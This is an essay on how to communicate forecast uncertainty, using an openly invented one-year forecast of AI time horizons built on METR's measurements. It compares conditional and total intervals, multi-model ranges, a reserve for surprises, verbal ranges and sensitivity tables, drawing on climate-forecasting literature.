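The following forecast is invented, but several of its inputs come from METR's results. It starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, the value METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, and assumes a doubling every four months. Three doublings in a year give 96 hours. The forecaster assigns a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings to the starting value, 0.5 to the year's growth and 1.1 to the discrepancy δ. If the errors are independent and normal,

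$$s_{\text{conditional}}=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71,\qquad s_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2+1.1^2}=1.31$$

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is a factor of 2.2 without δ and 4.4 with it. The forecaster could publish any of these:

| Form | Forecast for one year ahead |
|---|---|
| Conditional interval | 43 to 215 hours (90%), if the exponential trend continues |
| Total interval | 22 to 426 hours (90%) |
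| Several models | 19 to 98, 37 to 185 or 93 to 468 hours (90% each), depending on the fitting window |
| Reserved probability | 22 to 426 hours (86%), including a 10% chance that the model fails |
| Words | Probably between a few days and a few months of full-time work |

Only some of the inputs are close to measurements. The 0.5 for the starting value matches METR's typical uncertainty of a factor of two either way, if that is a 95% range. The four-month doubling time is a choice among several fitted values. The 0.5 for growth is a judgement, and a cautious one, because METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 implies about 0.3.

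METR's three fitting windows give growth rates of 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, and the 1.1 for δ is their standard deviation. Using it as the size of the model's error is a judgement. It could be too small, because every AI model in the shortest window is also in the other two, so the three rates differ less than rates from separate data sets would. It could also be too large, because part of the spread is noise that the 0.5 for growth already covers.

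### The conditional interval

Readers who have their own view of whether the trend will last can use a conditional interval by adding their own δ, but the interval misleads readers who overlook the condition. Suppose a government agency will start preparing for month-long AI tasks if the chance of a 167-hour horizon within a year is above 20%. It would wait if it relied on the conditional forecast of 13%, but start preparing if it relied on the total forecast of 27%.

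The condition a forecast depends on should therefore appear in the same sentence as the numbers, and it should be specific. If the condition is "if the exponential trend continues", readers can watch whether the trend holds, whereas "subject to model assumptions" could be added to any forecast.

A label can also leave out conditions that the forecaster hasn't noticed. The calculation above treats the errors in the starting value and the growth rate as independent, but an overestimate of the latest horizon raises both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the conditional interval would be 36 to 258 hours.

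### The total interval

Decision-makers can use a total interval without having to know how much to distrust the model. But "22 to 426 hours" looks like a measurement, even though δ, which is a judgement, accounts for 71% of the variance. Publishing the conditional interval beside it shows how much that judgement widens the range.

A forecaster can also keep the narrower range and lower its probability, as the IPCC has done. With δ included, the range of 43 to 215 hours has a probability of 63%. This approach is easy to explain and doesn't imply that anyone has measured the outer limits.

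Widening the interval does not correct its centre. A forecaster who finds METR's correction for noise in the task lengths convincing should start from about 7.5 hours instead of 12, which lowers the central forecast from 96 hours to 60 and the total interval to 14 to 266 hours. Keeping the centre at 96 and calling the correction "uncertainty" would misreport what the forecaster believes.

Frigg and colleagues would trust a discrepancy term only if, among other conditions, there is evidence that the models behind it share no known shortcoming and that a normal distribution can represent the errors. The δ in this example fails the first condition because all three windows use METR's tasks. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, go further and count calculating a discrepancy among the techniques that assume a perfect model. They say the results of such techniques apply only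 inside the model until someone asserts that the assumptions hold well enough in the world. A total interval is therefore also conditional, because it depends on the assumed size and shape of δ, but it is still better than assuming no error.

### Several models side by side

Presenting the three windows separately shows which assumption causes the disagreement. A reader who thinks developers' methods changed permanently in 2024 can use the fastest trend. Planners can look for measures that would work under all three. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts this way and compare it to defence planning, where planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

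Readers may still turn the list into a probability distribution, by treating the models as equally likely or taking 19 and 468 hours as the limits of what could happen. In *Reframing the Reliability of Models*, Petersen and Smith distinguish a statistical range, which has a probability attached, from a scenario range, which is a set of plausible "what if" cases. They warn against treating the spread of several models as a statistical measure of uncertainty. Thompson and Smith give a mathematical reason. A model has a finite number of starting values to vary, but there are infinitely many possible model structures, and nobody has a rule for sampling them fairly.

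Some formal methods have the same flaw. Parker and Risbey describe a climate technique called Reliability Ensemble Averaging, which gives zero probability to any interval of change that no model predicts. In the AI example, a similar method would rule out any growth rate other than the three that METR happened to fit.

The combined range of 19 to 468 hours is close to the total interval of 22 to 426 hours. Their similarity isn't independent support for either, since the forecaster took δ from the same three windows.

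### A reserve for surprises

The forecaster can also state a probability that the model will fail altogether. In *Probabilistic prediction without probabilities*, Smith (2012) proposes asking experts for the probability of a "big surprise" and argues that a probability forecast is incomplete without an estimate of how likely it is to be irrelevant. Smith and Petersen make a similar recommendation in *Variations on Reliability*, quoted by Curry (2013) in *Reflection on reliability of climate models*, that scientists should ideally state the probability that their account of the uncertainty will mislead decision-makers.

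Thompson and Smith define a big surprise as something important that a model cannot reproduce. Such a surprise invalidates the model's probabilities instead of updating them. For the trend forecast, a big surprise might be a new training method that removes the need for most of today's compute, or a war that halts chip production. Slightly slower growth would not be one, because δ already covers it.

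If s is the probability of a surprise, the probability of any event A is

$$P(A)=(1-s)\,P_{\text{model}}(A)+s\,P_{\text{surprise}}(A)$$

In the example s is 10%, and the forecaster represents a surprise by a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3 doublings. This wide component has a 47% chance of falling outside 22 to 426 hours, so the total chance of falling outside is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 14%. The reserve has a much larger effect on extreme outcomes:

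| Horizon after one year | Conditional | Total | Total with 10% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours or less | 0.001% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 80 hours or more | 64% | 58% | 58% |
| 2,000 hours or more | Below 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The choice of form hardly affects whether two-week tasks (80 hours) are judged more likely than not. But the reserve raises the probability of a horizon of a full working year (2,000 hours) about twentyfold, which matters to someone insuring against that outcome.

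That increase depends on the shape of the wide component, which is pure judgement. If a forecaster prefers not to describe a surprise at all, the formula gives only limits. The chance of falling outside 22 to 426 hours is then between 9% and 19%, and the chance of a horizon of 2,000 hours or more is between 0.04% and 10%. Parker and Risbey would probably favour this version. They think forecasters can rarely if ever justify a precise probability of surprise, and that allowing for surprise should usually make the whole report less precise.

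Can anyone estimate the risk of something they haven't thought of? Parker and Risbey reply that one can recognise the conditions that make surprises more likely without knowing what the surprise will be. They list five:

- The system is complex and nonlinear.
- The forecaster knows little about how it works.
- The forecaster is overconfident.
- The system has caused surprises before.
- Conditions are new, especially if they are changing quickly.

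All of these clearly apply to AI progress except overconfidence, which forecasters find hard to see in themselves. These factors justify a substantial reserve but don't show whether it should be 5% or 20%. In the example, a 5% reserve would put the chance of falling outside the interval at 12%, and a 20% reserve would put it at 17%.

The probability reserved for model error should grow with lead time. *Predictability and Understanding of Our Climate Risk* recommends stating the probability of a big surprise as a function of lead time. If the risk of a big surprise were a constant 10% a year, it would be 19% over two years and 41% over five. The paper also recommends publishing a minority opinion alongside each large set of projections.

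Readers can mistake the reserve for the probability of a disaster, or for the probability that the outcome will fall outside the published range. In the example, 53% of surprises would still fall inside the range of 22 to 426 hours, so an outcome inside it wouldn't prove that the model had worked.

Smith also proposes replacing fair odds with "sustainable odds", which someone using an imperfect model could offer repeatedly and still expect to break even. One simple way to construct them is to use the limits from the formula, which are 24% and 34% for a horizon of at least 167 hours. A cautious bookmaker would price a bet on the event as if it had a 34% chance of happening, and a bet against it as if it had a 76% chance of not happening. These add up to 110%, and the extra 10% protects the bookmaker against the model's failure. Such odds show a forecaster's distrust of the model, which a single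 probability hides, but a planner who needs to compare expected costs can't use them as ordinary probabilities.

### A range in words

The evidence does not always justify numerical probabilities. Parker and Risbey describe a scale of reports, from most to least precise: a full probability distribution, ranges with exact or approximate probabilities, an order of magnitude, a direction of change, and an admission that almost nothing is known. They criticise forecasters who decide on precise probabilities before asking whether the evidence supports them. To choose a level, a forecaster can try to justify the ends of the range and the shape of the distribution, and move to a less precise form if they can't.

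When the worked forecast is extended to five years, words express the result better than a number. Fifteen doublings from 12 hours give about 390,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of full-time work. Nobody has a task of that length to test the forecast on, and it is unclear what success would mean. The calculation supports little more than saying "far beyond the longest tasks that anyone can now measure, if the trend continues."

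Parker and Risbey also suggest a test for a range of plausible values. The forecaster imagines an outcome 10% above the top of the range and asks how it might happen. If an explanation comes easily, the range is too narrow. (This test doesn't suit a 90% interval, which is meant to leave out some outcomes that one can easily imagine.)

Readers assign different probabilities to the same words. One reader may take "probably between a few days and a few months" to mean a 55% chance and another 95%, and almost no outcome would prove the forecaster wrong. Defining the words helps. If "likely" means at least 66%, as it does for the IPCC, the forecaster can't call the range of 43 to 215 hours likely, because its total probability is 63%.

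Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to avoid giving numbers. They trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but Knight meant subjective probability and expected that it could be quantified. The complaint is fair for a forecast one year ahead that draws on years of measurements.

A forecast needs words for uncertainty that its numbers don't cover at all. Smith and Petersen ask scientists to name the "relevant dominant uncertainty", the one most likely to change the decision. In their example, a detailed probability distribution for the fuel an aircraft needs to cross the Atlantic is of little value to the pilot if metal fatigue may cause the wings to come off. Similarly, an employer might care most about whether METR's tasks resemble the company's own work, which no interval around 96 hours addresses.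 Curry likes the idea but points out that it is often unclear which uncertainty is dominant. In that case, a forecaster can at least name the leading candidates.

### Is widening by judgement arbitrary?

Critics can fairly say that another forecaster might have set δ to 0.5 or 2 doublings, and that the data wouldn't prove either choice wrong. They might add that a wide enough interval can contain any outcome, which makes the forecast unfalsifiable.

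The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that omitting δ sets it to zero. Thompson and Smith write that taking a model's output at face value amounts to an implicit expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect, and that this can often be shown to be false. The reply is a good argument against zero. It provides no support for 1.1, so the forecaster should also show how much the choice matters:

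| Standard deviation of δ, in doublings | 90% interval | Chance of at least 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 to 215 hours | 13% |
| 0.5 | 36 to 258 hours | 18% |
| 1.1 | 22 to 426 hours | 27% |
| 2 | 9 to 1,080 hours | 35% |

An agency with a threshold of 10% or 40% would make the same decision whichever row it used, so it needn't argue about δ. If the threshold is 20%, the decision depends on the judgement about δ, and the agency should know that. The last three rows can be summarised as a chance of roughly 20 to 35%.

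Judgement is also a normal part of forecasting from sparse data. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) write that risk assessors whose data are only partly relevant can adjust the distribution derived from those data, rely openly on judgement or collect more data. The value of collecting more depends on how the assessors represent what they already know. A forecaster who omits δ will therefore tend to undervalue new tests, because the question already looks nearly settled.

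Forecasters can also test their judgement on other questions. One measure, which Parker and Risbey call the surprise index, is how often the truth falls outside a person's 98% intervals. It should be 2%, and a forecaster with a much higher figure has reason to widen the next interval. The index reflects the forecaster's judgement more than the error of any particular model, so it can't replace an estimate of δ.

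The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker, because a wide interval scores worse when the outcome falls near the middle of the forecast. A local scoring rule rewards forecasters only for the probability density they gave to the outcome. (Smith mentions that I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that Met Office staff receive bonuses for improving such a score.) If the horizon turns out to be 96 hours, the conditional forecast gave that outcome 1.8 times the density that the total forecast did, and it scores better for any outcome between about 50 and 183 hours. At 24 hours, the total forecast gave nine times the density that the conditional forecast did.

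It takes a series of outcomes to show whether δ was too large. If the narrow forecast were correct, the outcomes of ten independent forecasts like this one would typically favour it by about 14 to 1. Evidence about the reserve accumulates more slowly, since a forecaster who correctly gives ten independent forecasts a 10% chance of surprise still has a 35% chance of seeing none. The critics' objection does apply to a forecaster who widens the interval after seeing the result, so the forecaster needs to publish δ and s in advance.

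### Making the forecast checkable

The worked forecast would also be hard to check in practice, because METR's version 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and the total forecast gives a 90% chance that the horizon will be longer than that. METR would have to infer the horizon from the shape of the fitted curve. With the slope of 0.6 that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, a model with a 96-hour horizon (the centre of the forecast) would complete 67% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 215-hour horizon (the top of the conditional interval) would complete 77%. Even 30 independent tasks of that length would give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the suite could barely distinguish the two models.

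Waiting for a suite with longer tasks introduces a different error, because a new suite can change the scale of the measurements. Another change as large as the one Costa estimated would raise the central forecast from 96 to about 146 hours. The forecaster should therefore name the suite and state in advance how to convert the result if METR replaces it.

It is better to forecast a quantity that the existing suite can measure. With the same slope, the forecast of 96 hours for the 50% horizon becomes about 9.5 hours for the 80% horizon, with a total interval of 2 to 42 hours. The result now has about a 90% chance of being below 30 hours, although this also depends on whether the slope stays the same. The forecaster could also avoid the fitted curve by predicting the success rate on the longest existing tasks.

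A forecast should also state how far ahead it is reliable. Thompson and Smith describe work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release funds. Forecasts for a 2018 heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which was long enough to act on. When a forecast would contain almost no information, they think saying so is useful because people can then spend their limited time on other evidence.

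For the AI forecast, the errors in growth and δ both double if the lead time doubles. After two years the central forecast is 768 hours and the total 90% interval is roughly 46 to 12,800 hours, from about a week of full-time work to more than six years. Few decisions would be the same at both ends, so the forecaster might reasonably decline to publish numbers beyond the first year. A published version could read:

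> One year after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, we expect the best AI model to have a 50% time horizon of about 96 hours on software tasks like METR's. If the exponential trend continues, the 90% range is 43 to 215 hours. Allowing for errors in the trend model, it is 22 to 426 hours. The size of that allowance is our judgement, based on three overlapping fits to the same data. We also see roughly a 10% chance of a development that would make these figures irrelevant. We cannot check this forecast reliably with METR's version 1.1 suite, so we will score ourselves on the 80% horizon, which we expect to be between 2 and 42 hours. We do not intend these figures to be extended beyond one year.
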